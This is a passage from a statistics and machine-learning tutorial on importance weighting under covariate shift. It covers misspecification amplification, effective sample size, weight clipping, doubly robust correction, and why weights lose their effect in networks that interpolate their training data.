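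Their construction needs only two functions. The first, $\bar f$, is off by exactly $\varepsilon$ at every input. The second, $f_{\text{bad}}$, is exactly right except on a fraction $1/C$ of the training inputs, where it is off by slightly less than $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 9$:

1. The training error of $\bar f$ is $0.1^2 = 0.01$.
2. $f_{\text{bad}}$ is off by slightly less than 0.3 on a ninth of the inputs, so its training error is slightly less than $0.3^2/9 = 0.01$.
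3. Ordinary training therefore returns $f_{\text{bad}}$.
4. If the test inputs all come from that ninth, the test error is about 0.09, while $\bar f$ would still have 0.01.

Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification, because the density ratio multiplies an error that more data cannot remove. With unlimited data, the test error cannot exceed $C\varepsilon^2$, because the learned function has a training error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ and moving to the test distribution multiplies that by at most $C$.

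The importance weights would solve the problem if the developer knew them. Here they are 9 on the critical ninth and 0 elsewhere, which gives weighted errors of 0.01 for $\bar f$ and about 0.09 for $f_{\text{bad}}$. The problem is difficult when the developer doesn't know the model's future inputs at training time.

Two other natural remedies also fail. The first is to let training return a blend of the two functions. In the example, the best blend is almost exactly half and half. It is off by 0.2 on the critical ninth, giving a test error of 0.04, which still grows with $C$. The second is to minimise the largest error instead of the average, but noise can badly distort the result. Suppose an outcome is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the class contains only the constants 1/4 and 1/2. The correct answer, 1/4, misses some outcomes by 3/4, while 1/2 misses every outcome by 1/2,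 so the method returns 1/2.

It matters that $\bar f$ is close to the truth at every input, not just on average. A class containing only $f_{\text{bad}}$ would still have a small average error in training, but no method restricted to that class could avoid the large test error.

### Disagreement-based regression

Amortila and colleagues propose a remedy for the case where a good function does exist. In the example, $f_{\text{bad}}$ wins by being slightly better than $\bar f$ at a great many inputs, which makes up for being much worse at a few. Their method, disagreement-based regression, ignores the inputs where two functions make similar predictions:

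$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F}\; \max_{g \in F}\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, |f(x_i)-g(x_i)| \ge \tau} \Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2 - (g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big]$$

For each candidate $f$ and each rival $g$, the method measures how much worse $f$ does than $g$ on only the examples where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$. The score of $f$ is the largest of these gaps across all rivals, and the method returns the candidate with the lowest score.

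This works because $\bar f$ is itself one of the rivals. At the inputs the comparison leaves out, the candidate is within $\tau$ of $\bar f$ and therefore within $\tau + \varepsilon$ of the truth, so leaving them out cannot hide a large error. At the remaining inputs, if $\tau$ is at least $2\varepsilon$, the candidate is at least as far from the truth as $\bar f$ is, so it has no small advantages there that could offset a large error elsewhere.

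For example, suppose $\varepsilon$ is still 0.1 but $C = 25$, so that $f_{\text{bad}}$ is off by almost 0.5 on one input in 25. Ordinary training returns $f_{\text{bad}}$, with a test error of almost 0.25. With $\tau = 0.3$, the comparison excludes most inputs, because $f_{\text{bad}}$ and $\bar f$ differ there by only 0.1. It includes the critical inputs, where they differ by almost 0.4 and the squared errors are almost 0.25 for $f_{\text{bad}}$ and 0.01 for $\bar f$. The method therefore returns $\bar f$, and the test error falls to 0.01.

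With $\tau = 3\varepsilon$, their theorem guarantees a test error of at most

$$17\,\varepsilon^2 + O\!\left(\frac{C \log(|F|/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $|F|$ is the number of functions in the class. $C$ now multiplies only the second term, which disappears as the data grow. The 17 comes from allowing errors of up to $4\varepsilon$ at the ignored inputs, which contribute $16\varepsilon^2$, plus $\varepsilon^2$ for the rest.

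With unlimited data, ordinary training has an error of at most $C\varepsilon^2$, so the new guarantee is better only when $C$ exceeds 17. In the earlier example, with $C = 9$, the two functions always differ by less than 0.3, so the method ignores every input and has no basis for choosing between them. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the 17 to 10, but convergence is then slower, and they do not know the best possible constant.

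The theorem also assumes a finite class and bounded outputs, though its authors expect that both assumptions can be relaxed. The threshold depends on $\varepsilon$, which a developer would rarely know, but a variant of the method can set it from the data. Computation is a bigger obstacle. The method compares all pairs of functions, and the objective jumps whenever an example enters or leaves a comparison, so gradient descent is of little use. The paper has no experiments and does not establish how common or serious amplification is in practice. For now, the method mainly proves that the training data contains the information needed to avoid amplification, even though ordinary training does not use it.

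The method also applies to offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a log of past decisions. The new policy will meet different situations from those in the log, so the problem always involves covariate shift. The standard algorithm's guarantee includes a loss proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which the method reduces to one proportional to $\varepsilon$. This improvement requires the log to cover every situation that the candidate policies could reach. Under a weaker coverage condition that is also common, earlier results imply that amplification is unavoidable.

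### Fitting the model twice

If a model class contains the true function, weighted and unweighted training both aim at that function, and their results should differ only by sampling noise. Anyone with a set of weights can therefore compare the two results to test whether the class contains the truth. DuMouchel and Duncan (1983) proposed this test in *Using Sample Survey Weights in Multiple Regression Analyses of Stratified Samples* for surveys that deliberately over-represent some groups. Analysts disagreed about whether a regression should correct for the over-representation. DuMouchel and Duncan fit the regression with and without the survey weights and use the difference to help choose the model.

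We can again fit a straight line to $y = x^2$, with inputs sampled evenly from $[0,2]$ and a population in which the upper half of that range is three times as common as the lower half. The slope is 2 without weighting and 2.15 with it. If the outputs have noise with a standard deviation of 1, this difference of 0.15 is about 1.3 standard errors in a sample of 25, which could easily be chance. In a sample of 400 it is about 5 standard errors, and a straight line is no longer credible as the true relationship.

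DuMouchel and Duncan applied the test to data on how much education a sample of young adults had completed. Their first model added up the effects of family background and surroundings. When the test showed a large difference, they changed the model class instead of just choosing which set of weights to use. The revised model let the effect of county unemployment vary with race and the effect of the mother's education vary with sex.

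Bollen, Biemer and colleagues (2016), in *Are Survey Weights Needed?*, reviewed the tests statisticians have developed since then. They found that researchers rarely test whether they need weights and often follow the custom of their field instead.

A significant difference can mean that the weights carry information the model lacks, rather than that the model has the wrong shape. Bollen and colleagues sort nearly all the tests into two kinds. One kind compares the coefficients, as above, and the other checks whether the weights help predict the output once the inputs are known. The documentation of svytest, a software package for these tests, describes the two as theoretically equivalent. With the income-based survey weights mentioned earlier, adding income to the model might help, but adding a quadratic term would not.

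Agreement between the weighted and unweighted fits is even weaker evidence. Kato and colleagues say only that the training and test minimizers *may* differ under misspecification, and sometimes they don't. For the curve $x^2$, any weighting that is symmetric about $x = 1$ gives a slope of 2. If half the weight is at 0.42 and half at 1.58, the intercept also matches the unweighted fit. Both fits then give the line $2x - 2/3$, even though it is off by two thirds at both ends.

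Trying many weightings makes such a coincidence less likely. Buja and colleagues used nine for each input in the Los Angeles data, but they still describe a changing coefficient as sufficient but not necessary evidence of misspecification. They care more about where the coefficient changes and by how much than about whether the model is misspecified. The coefficient on industrial land use was the most stable of those they examined, so a single slope describes that relation fairly well, even though the data do not clearly distinguish the slope from zero.

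No choice of weights can test the model on inputs missing from the sample, such as the 30 km ride in the taxi example.

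## What weighting costs when data are finite or the weights are wrong

Correct importance weights make the training risk equal the intended risk on average over all the samples a developer might have drawn, but the two can be far apart in any one sample. In the earlier survey example, 90 percent of answers to question A and 20 percent of answers to question B are yes. Suppose nine in ten recorded answers are to A, while nine in ten future users will ask about B. Each answer to A then has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each answer to B has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The best single number for the intended mix is 0.27.

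With only ten randomly drawn answers, there is a 35 percent chance that none is to B, in which case the model learns only about A. There is a 39 percent chance that exactly one is to B, and that answer gets 90 percent of the total weight. The model then learns roughly 0.09 if the answer is no and 0.99 if it is yes.

Weighted risk estimates from small data sets also tend to be too low more often than too high. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, simulated a training distribution slightly narrower than the intended one, so that outlying inputs were rare in training and had large weights. They estimated the risk of one fixed classifier on 10,000 small data sets. Most data sets contained no outlying inputs and gave estimates that were too low, while a few contained some and gave estimates that were much too high.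 With two examples per data set, low estimates outnumbered high ones two to one. With 32 examples, the imbalance had almost disappeared, but the simulated shift was mild and affected only a single input. A developer who tests a model on a small weighted data set can therefore expect to underestimate its risk slightly most of the time.

### Effective sample size

Suppose every answer has the same variance $\sigma^2$. A weighted average of the answers then has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $k$ answers has variance $\sigma^2/k$. The two are equal when $k$ is

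$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which statisticians call the effective sample size. It equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates.

For a survey with 900 answers to A and 100 to B, the weights add up to 100 + 900 = 1,000, and their squares add up to about 11 + 8,100 = 8,111. The effective sample size after weighting is 1,000,000/8,111, or about 123, which is about an eighth of the 1,000 answers collected.

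The formula uses only the weights, so it is only approximate when some outputs are noisier than others. It works well here. The single-number model's estimate of 0.27 has a standard error of 0.036, and a survey with the intended proportions of A and B would need 118 answers to get the same standard error.

Part of the loss comes from the small sample rather than the weighting. The pollster has only 100 answers to B, the question that matters most, so a model with one number per question would also estimate B's number only to within about 0.04, whatever the weights.

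### Guarantees based on the squared weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the average squared weight, $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$, largely determines how far the weighted training risk can be from the intended risk. The average weight is always 1, so $\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ is 1 without any shift and grows as the weights become more uneven. In the survey it is 8.11. For a loss between 0 and 1, weights no larger than $M$ and a fixed function $f$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

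$$R_p(f) \;\le\; \hat R_w(f) + \frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R_w$ is the weighted average loss on the sample. To cover every function in a finite class at once, $\log(1/\delta)$ becomes $\log|F| + \log(1/\delta)$.

With the survey's 1,000 answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the last two terms add up to 0.24, compared with 0.08 if the sample already had the intended proportions. Most of this comes from the square root, which contains the effective sample size, $n/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) proves that $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]$ as the sample grows.

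Cortes and colleagues also give a lower bound. If the class contains a function that is wrong everywhere, then with at least a small fixed probability, some function's weighted training risk differs from its true risk by at least $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_q[w^2]-1)/4n}$. A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on the squared weights.

Unbounded weights can do little harm if the average squared weight is small. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (Shalizi, 2012) considers two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.05 apart. Their density ratio grows without limit in one tail, but inputs that far out almost never occur. The average squared weight is therefore only 1.0025, and 1,000 weighted examples give about as much information as 997 unweighted ones. Cortes and colleagues prove an error bound for unbounded weights that requires only a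 finite average squared weight, although it shrinks with the number of examples $n$ like $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

The average squared weight can be infinite. For normal distributions, this happens when the training data's standard deviation is less than about 0.71 times that of the intended distribution. Cortes and colleagues tested two ratios on a simple classification task. At 0.75, the weighted classifier learned quickly. At 0.3, its error was still near 50 percent after 5,000 examples, because a few extreme points determined the result.

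The effective sample size also depends heavily on the number of input features. Suppose the intended distribution differs from the training distribution by half a standard deviation in each of several independent, normally distributed features. With one such feature, the effective sample size is 78 percent of $n$. With ten it is 8 percent, and with twenty it is 0.7 percent. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never raises this percentage in the large-sample limit. The reduction is the same whether or not the feature helps predict the output, so they recommend selecting features before weighting.

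### Clipping and flattening

Developers often make the weights less extreme on purpose. Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold with the threshold itself. Flattening, the in-between option that Shimodaira proposed, raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the survey, they have these effects on the single-number model:

| Weights | Each A | Each B | Effective sample size | Model's answer | Standard error |
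|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.11 | 9 | 123 | 0.27 | 0.036 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.11 | 3 | 176 | 0.375 | 0.030 |
| Flattened, power 0.5 | 0.33 | 3 | 360 | 0.55 | 0.021 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.010 |

Each step down the table reduces the variance between samples but increases the bias, moving the answer further from 0.27. Clipping at 3 is a bad trade here because it lowers the standard error by 0.006 but adds a bias of 0.105. More data would shrink the standard error but not the bias, so clipping at 3 gives a smaller mean squared error only in surveys with fewer than about 35 answers.

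A realizable model has no such bias. With one number per question, the model learns 0.9 and 0.2 in every row, apart from sampling noise. The single-number model would also be realizable if the two questions had the same proportion of yeses. If that proportion were one half, the estimate would be unbiased with or without weights, but its standard error would be 0.045 with full weights and 0.016 with none, so weighting would only add noise.

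Support for clipping is mixed. In the classification task with a ratio of 0.75, Cortes and colleagues found that clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1 percent of the weights, when it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are correct than when they are estimation errors. In the same task, they got better results by sorting the weights into groups and replacing each weight with its group's average. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, which tests each option on held-out data. The classifier learned faster with these averages than with the full weights. For kernel ridge regression, Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that a well-chosen clipping threshold can speed up convergence when the weights are unbounded.

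### Weights that must be estimated

So far we have assumed that the weights are known. In practice, a developer usually has to estimate the density ratio from labelled examples from the sampling distribution and unlabelled inputs from the intended one. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing works poorly, because division magnifies errors wherever the sampling density is small. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. If the sets are equally large and the classifier assigns an input a 90 percent probability of coming from the intended set, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

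An error in the ratio means the model is trained for the wrong distribution. If 90 percent of future questions will be about B but the pollster expects 80 percent, the single-number model learns 0.34 instead of 0.27, however many answers there are. Even when the estimated ratio converges to the true one, Kato and colleagues point out that it typically does so more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the usual rate for a model's parameters, and can therefore slow the parameters' convergence.

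Their remedy is a doubly robust correction, which adds a second estimate as insurance. Alongside the estimated ratio $\hat r$, the developer fits a flexible regression $\hat f$ that predicts the average output at each input. The model $g$ then minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r(x_i)\Big[(y_i-g(x_i))^2-(\hat f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2\Big] + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat f(\tilde x_j)-g(\tilde x_j)\big)^2,$$

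where the $\tilde x_j$ are the $m$ unlabelled inputs from the intended distribution. The last sum treats the predictions of $\hat f$ as if they were the missing labels, and the weighted sum uses the real labels to correct for errors in $\hat f$. To avoid fitting the same noise twice, Kato and colleagues estimate $\hat r$ and $\hat f$ on one half of the data, evaluate the objective on the other half, and then swap the halves.

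For a model with a single number, the solution is the average of $\hat f$ over the intended inputs plus the weighted average of the residuals $y - \hat f(x)$. Three versions of the survey show how this works:

- If $\hat f$ is exactly right, the residuals average zero for each question. The answer is 0.27 even with the pollster's wrong ratio.
- If $\hat f$ predicts 0.5 for both questions but the ratio is right, the result is 0.5 − 0.23, which is again 0.27.
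- If $\hat f$ predicts 0.8 and 0.3 and the ratio is wrong as well, the result is 0.29. Weighting alone would give 0.34.

In the last case, the error is 0.02 instead of 0.07 because the method multiplies the errors in the ratio by the errors in $\hat f$, and the product of two small errors is smaller than either. This protection requires either a richer class for $\hat f$ than for $g$ or an accurate ratio. A developer with a good $\hat f$ could deploy it instead of $g$, so the method mainly suits people who need a simple $g$, for example to interpret its coefficients.

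### Weighting in a learned representation

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, address the noise that irrelevant features add to importance weighting. Suppose a hospital's new patients differ from its old ones in both age and postcode, but only age affects the disease. Ordinary importance weights adjust for both differences, but adjusting for postcode only adds noise.

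Their method has three stages, each with its own data:

1. Learn a representation, a short list of numbers computed from the input, that keeps the information relevant to the output.
2. Estimate the density ratio between the two distributions of this representation, using a classifier.
3. Train the predictor on the representation with these weights.

Each representation's new weight is the average of the original weights of all training inputs that share it. If the representation is sufficient, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the output, this averaging leaves the intended risk unchanged. It also lowers the variance of the weighted loss whenever the original weights differ among inputs with the same representation.

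The ratio is also easier to estimate in fewer dimensions. In their bounds, the error from estimating it with $m$ inputs shrinks roughly like $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\beta$ measures how smooth the ratio is. If $\beta = 2$, ten times as much data lowers this term by about 4 percent in 100 dimensions and by 40 percent in 5.

One of their theorems covers misspecified classes, assuming a fixed sufficient representation, a predictor class with a fixed number of parameters, a bounded ratio and sufficiently accurate weights. The expected excess risk over the best member of the class is then a constant divided by $n$, plus smaller terms. The constant is lower for the new weights whenever the original weights vary among inputs that share a representation and the predictor can respond to those inputs. Estimates under both sets of weights approach the same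 imperfect model, so the representation does not correct the misspecification.

Jiao and colleagues work this out for a model that predicts one constant probability. The training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and only one of them affects the output. Suppose the chance of a yes rises from 0.1 to 0.9 along that input, and the intended density rises from 0.1 to 1.9 along it and along each of ten irrelevant inputs. The best constant is then 0.62. By their formulas, the excess risk is about 0.59/$n$ with the new weights and 6.4/$n$ with the original ones. Unweighted training converges to 0.5, and its excess risk levels off at 0.029. So the original weights, although exactly right, would beat unweighted training only after roughly 200 examples.

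The experiments support the idea for networks trained from scratch. The method had the highest accuracy of four variants on all six datasets. On one dataset, it reached 91 percent, compared with 85 percent for the same kind of representation without weights and 82 percent with weights estimated from the original inputs. With pretrained networks, however, the method did worse than every competitor, including ordinary unweighted training, on three of the four sources in one set of tests on photographs. These experiments used flattened weights, which the theorems do not cover.

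Sufficiency is a strong assumption. If the representation omits relevant information, its relation to the output can differ between the training and intended distributions. When it does, even correct weights on the representation do not recover the intended risk.

### Whether to weight

Whether to use weights depends on how far the model class is from the truth and how uneven the weights are. Ge and colleagues favour unweighted training when the class is correct, and show that weighting can be necessary when it is wrong. Most real cases lie in between, and the survey gives an idea of when weighting becomes the better choice.

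Suppose about half of people say yes to each question, but the two proportions differ by a gap $\Delta$. Unweighted training gives the single-number model a bias of $0.8\Delta$. Full weights remove the bias but multiply the variance by about 8. With 1,000 answers, weighting gives the smaller mean squared error if the gap is more than about 5 percentage points, and with 100,000 answers that threshold falls to about half a point. A larger sample therefore strengthens the case for weighting a misspecified model. A richer model class weakens it by shrinking the bias, and extra input features weaken it by making the weights more uneven.

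The developer does not know the gap, but can fit the model with and without weights and compare the results, as in DuMouchel and Duncan's test. At the break-even point, the expected difference between the two fits equals one standard error of that difference. Conventional tests require a difference of about two standard errors, so a developer who adds weights only after a significant result will sometimes leave them out when they would have helped.

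## Why weights can lose their effect in networks that fit all their training data

Weights matter in a misspecified class because the model has to make errors somewhere. Many neural networks, however, have enough parameters to fit every training example, which is called interpolation. The training loss is then zero, or arbitrarily close to it. A weighted average of zeros is zero whatever the weights, so an interpolating network minimises every weighted training loss at once. There are usually infinitely many ways to interpolate, all with the same loss, so the solution that training reaches depends on where it starts and how the algorithm moves the parameters. This influence of the algorithm is called implicit bias.

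This case resembles the invariance claim, but fitting the sample is different from being able to represent the truth. Suppose the pollster's records include each respondent's name, and 90 of 100 people said yes to question A. A model that memorises each person's answer predicts a certain yes for 90 names and a certain no for the other 10. Its logarithmic loss on the training data is zero under any weights, but that loss does not determine what it predicts for a new respondent, for whom the right prediction is a 0.9 probability of yes.

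### How the algorithm chooses: squared loss

Suppose a taxi company has three surcharges, for night rides, airport rides and phone bookings. One receipt shows 3 euros extra for a night ride booked by phone, and another shows 3 euros extra for an airport ride booked by phone. These two receipts are not enough to determine the three surcharges, because surcharges of 1, 1 and 2 euros fit both receipts exactly, and so do 0, 0 and 3.

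Gradient descent changes the surcharges only in response to errors on the receipts. An error on the night receipt changes the night and phone surcharges by the same amount, and an error on the airport receipt does the same to the airport and phone surcharges. If all three start at zero, the phone surcharge always equals the sum of the other two. The only values that satisfy this and fit both receipts are 1 for night, 1 for airport and 2 for phone, so training ends there.

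With a weight of 100 on the night receipt, training still ends at 1, 1 and 2, but it takes a different path. It first moves almost to 1.50, 0 and 1.50, which fits the night receipt but predicts only 1.50 for the airport ride, and then slowly corrects the airport error. The weights would therefore have a large effect if a developer stopped training halfway, but none if the developer let it finish.

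The starting point does affect which solution training reaches. A run that began with the parameters at 0, 0 and 3 would stay there, because those values already fit both receipts. For a night ride to the airport without a phone booking, it would predict no surcharge instead of 2 euros. When training starts at zero, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters, a standard result that Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

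### Cross-entropy and the widest margin

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss applied to class labels. A yes-or-no classifier computes a score and predicts yes if the score is positive. Let $z$ be the score for a yes example and the negative of the score for a no example, so $z$ is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large.

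This loss never reaches zero. Once the classifier gets every training example right, doubling all the scores lowers the loss further, so the parameters keep growing for as long as training continues. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the parameters, meaning their sizes relative to each other. Data are separable if some classifier in the class labels them all correctly. For linear classifiers on separable data, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. As the scores grow, $e^{-z}$ shrinks fastest for examples far from the boundary, so the nearest examples eventually produce almost all of the gradient.

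A weight on an example has the same effect as a fixed shift in its score, because

$$100\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln 100)} \approx e^{-(z-4.6)}.$$

A shift of 4.6 is large when the scores are around 5 and negligible when they are around 500.

For example, suppose the data has one yes example at $x = 1$ with a weight of 100 and one no example at $x = -1$ with a weight of 1. The score is $ax + b$ and the loss is $e^{-z}$. For any slope $a$, the loss is lowest at $b = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 100 \approx 2.3$, so the boundary is at $-2.3/a$. With equal weights, the boundary is always at 0.

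| Slope $a$ | Boundary with a weight of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 |
| 10 | −0.23 |
| 20 | −0.12 |
| 100 | −0.02 |

The model predicts yes for an input at −0.3 when the slope is 5 and no when it is 10. But the slope grows only logarithmically with training time, so with a small, constant learning rate, reaching a slope of 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 10.

Soudry and colleagues found the same slow convergence for almost all separable datasets. The training loss after $t$ steps shrinks like $1/t$, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$. The loss can therefore appear to have converged long before the boundary stops moving.

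In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) give an even shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example such a weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times. Copies of a point do not change which points are nearest to the boundary, so the maximum-margin separator stays the same.

### The experiments of Byrd and Lipton

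Byrd and Lipton tested whether the same thing happens in practical networks, which the theorem for linear classifiers does not cover. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) with each of 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other.

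Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number. Networks trained with different weights also mostly agreed about individual images. For an average test image, 82 percent of the weightings gave the same label, compared with 78 percent agreement among networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not quite comparable, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

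The effect also faded in a language task. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it labeled paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and at that point the weights still have a clear effect.

One possible explanation is that the networks had learned the best classifier, which is the same under any weights because nearly every photograph clearly shows a cat or a dog. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5 percent of the training images in each class, so a cat photograph had a 5 percent chance of being labeled "dog". Since the weights depend on the label, they now change the best prediction. If images labeled "dog" have 256 times the weight of images labeled "cat", the weighted probability of "dog"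 for a cat photograph is 256 × 0.05 / (256 × 0.05 + 0.95), or 93 percent. A network that had learned the best classifier under these weights would call nearly every image a dog.

The networks fitted the flipped labels along with the correct ones, and the weights again had little effect on the proportion of dogs they predicted. The weights therefore lose their effect because the network fits the sample. This can be harmful when the developer wants the weights to shift the predictions, as in the correction for target shift, because an interpolating network may not make that shift. In another experiment, weights that matched a change in the class proportions at test time improved test accuracy early on, but the benefit wore off with more training.

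When Byrd and Lipton removed many training images of one class, the networks labelled more test images as the other class, and weights chosen to offset the imbalance failed to correct this shift. A small positive weight keeps an example in the set that the maximum-margin separator must classify, but a weight of zero removes it, which can change which examples are nearest to the boundary.

L2 regularisation, the penalty used in ridge regression, brought back some of the effect. It prevents the scores from growing without limit. In the example above, a penalty that stopped the slope at 5 would keep the boundary near −0.46. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, does not limit the scores, and it did not bring back the effect in the experiments. Byrd and Lipton point out that how much a given weight matters now depends on the strength of the penalty, which is awkward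 for developers because they would normally choose that strength for other reasons.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that in a residual network, another common design for images, the weights still mattered after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed batch normalisation. They could not explain why, since the final scores still grew large.

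### What the weights still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to weighted losses. For linear classifiers on separable data, they bound the distance between the trained direction and the maximum-margin direction after $t$ steps by a constant times

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}.$$

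Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the maximum margin, and $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be. The weights $w$ sum to 1, as do the numbers $p^*$, which measure how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin boundary. Only the examples nearest the boundary contribute. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is small when the weights resemble $p^*$, so extra weight on examples near the boundary can speed up training. The numerator stays fixed as $\log t$ grows, so no choice of weights changes the limit.

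Xu and colleagues show that when the data are only partly separable, the weights permanently affect the part of the solution that the inseparable examples determine. This is the misspecified case again, but only for the examples that the classifier cannot all get right at once.

The result for neural networks is weaker. It assumes that the network separates the data and that multiplying all its parameters by a constant multiplies its scores by a fixed power of that constant. The second assumption rules out some common network components. Under these assumptions, as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, the margin approaches the same maximum however the training examples are weighted. But networks with the same margin can make different predictions on new inputs, so the theorem doesn't establish that the weights have no effect on the learned function. The accompanying experiments use small artificial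 datasets and a network with five hidden units.

Xu and colleagues also bound the network's error on the intended distribution. The bound contains the square root of the average squared density ratio, which also appears in Cortes and colleagues' guarantees. A difference between the training and intended distributions can therefore still raise this bound on the error when the weights no longer affect the solution.

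### Weights that change during training

Developers sometimes adjust the weights during training, for instance by giving more weight to the group that currently has the highest loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, studied all such methods together. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) They define generalised reweighting as minimising a weighted average loss whose weights may change at every step. The definition covers fixed importance weights and group DRO, a form of worst-case training.

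For linear models with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues' proof follows the surcharge example. Each training step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. Changing the weights changes the multiples, but the total change in the parameters is always a combination of the same inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the outputs, so every method that reaches zero training error from the same starting point reaches the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues also prove that training reaches zero error if the learning rate is small enough and each weight settles to a positive value.

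In one experiment, a linear model with 784 parameters was trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all ended at the same parameters.

The theorem for neural networks covers fully connected networks so wide that they behave almost linearly in their parameters. When two such networks start from the same point and train for a long time, one with reweighting and one without, the difference between their predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. Real networks change their internal features much more during training than this idealisation allows, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion may not apply to them.

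If an L2 penalty is added, as is usually advised, the weights can matter much only if the penalty worsens the fit to the training data. If the penalised network's training loss still falls below a small number $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised, unweighted training by an amount of order at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. In the six-digit experiment, the three methods still agreed with one another when the penalty coefficient was 0.1, but not when it was 10, which kept the training loss above zero.

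For classification with cross-entropy, the result for training without a penalty covers only linear models. Without a penalty, a network's parameters grow without limit, and the linear approximation to the network then becomes inaccurate.

### The tail of the loss

Wang and colleagues argue that the weights lose their effect because of the exponential tail of cross-entropy, which turns a weight into a fixed shift in the score, and not because of interpolation alone. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin separator for a large family of losses that shrink faster than any power of $z$, but not for losses with heavier tails.

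Wang and colleagues therefore replace the tail with a polynomial, so that the loss shrinks like $1/z^\alpha$ for large $z$. For linear classifiers on separable data, the direction of the parameters then converges to the unit vector $\theta$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{w_i}{z_i(\theta)^{\alpha}},$$

among those that classify every example correctly. The weights stay in this formula however long training lasts. Applied to the example with a yes at 1 and a no at −1, a weight of 100 and $\alpha = 1$ make the final score of the yes example $\sqrt[3]{100}$, or about 4.6, times as far from zero as that of the no example. The boundary settles at about −0.65 instead of drifting back to 0.

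Because of the cube root, the correct importance weights are not always the best ones for an interpolating classifier. Wang and colleagues analysed two classes in a high-dimensional space, with $\tau$ times as many training examples from one class as from the other but equal numbers at test time. The correct importance weight for the rare class is $\tau$ times that of the common class, but in their analysis, balancing the two classes' influence on training requires a weight of about $\tau^3$. With that weight, the test error goes to zero as the problem grows if the class centres are far enough apart. In the same setting, the maximum-margin separator has a test error of at least one in eight if the imbalance is severe enough.

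They also trained networks on cats and dogs with ten times as many cats, and tested them on equal numbers. These are the average test accuracies over ten runs, in percent:

| Training | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Importance weights | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| Importance weights to the power 1.5 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| Importance weights, stopped early | 62.5 | 63.4 |

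The first three rows are for networks trained until they fitted all the training data. As the theory predicts, weights raised accuracy with the polynomially tailed loss but not with cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues attribute the apparent drop in accuracy with cross-entropy to large variation between runs.

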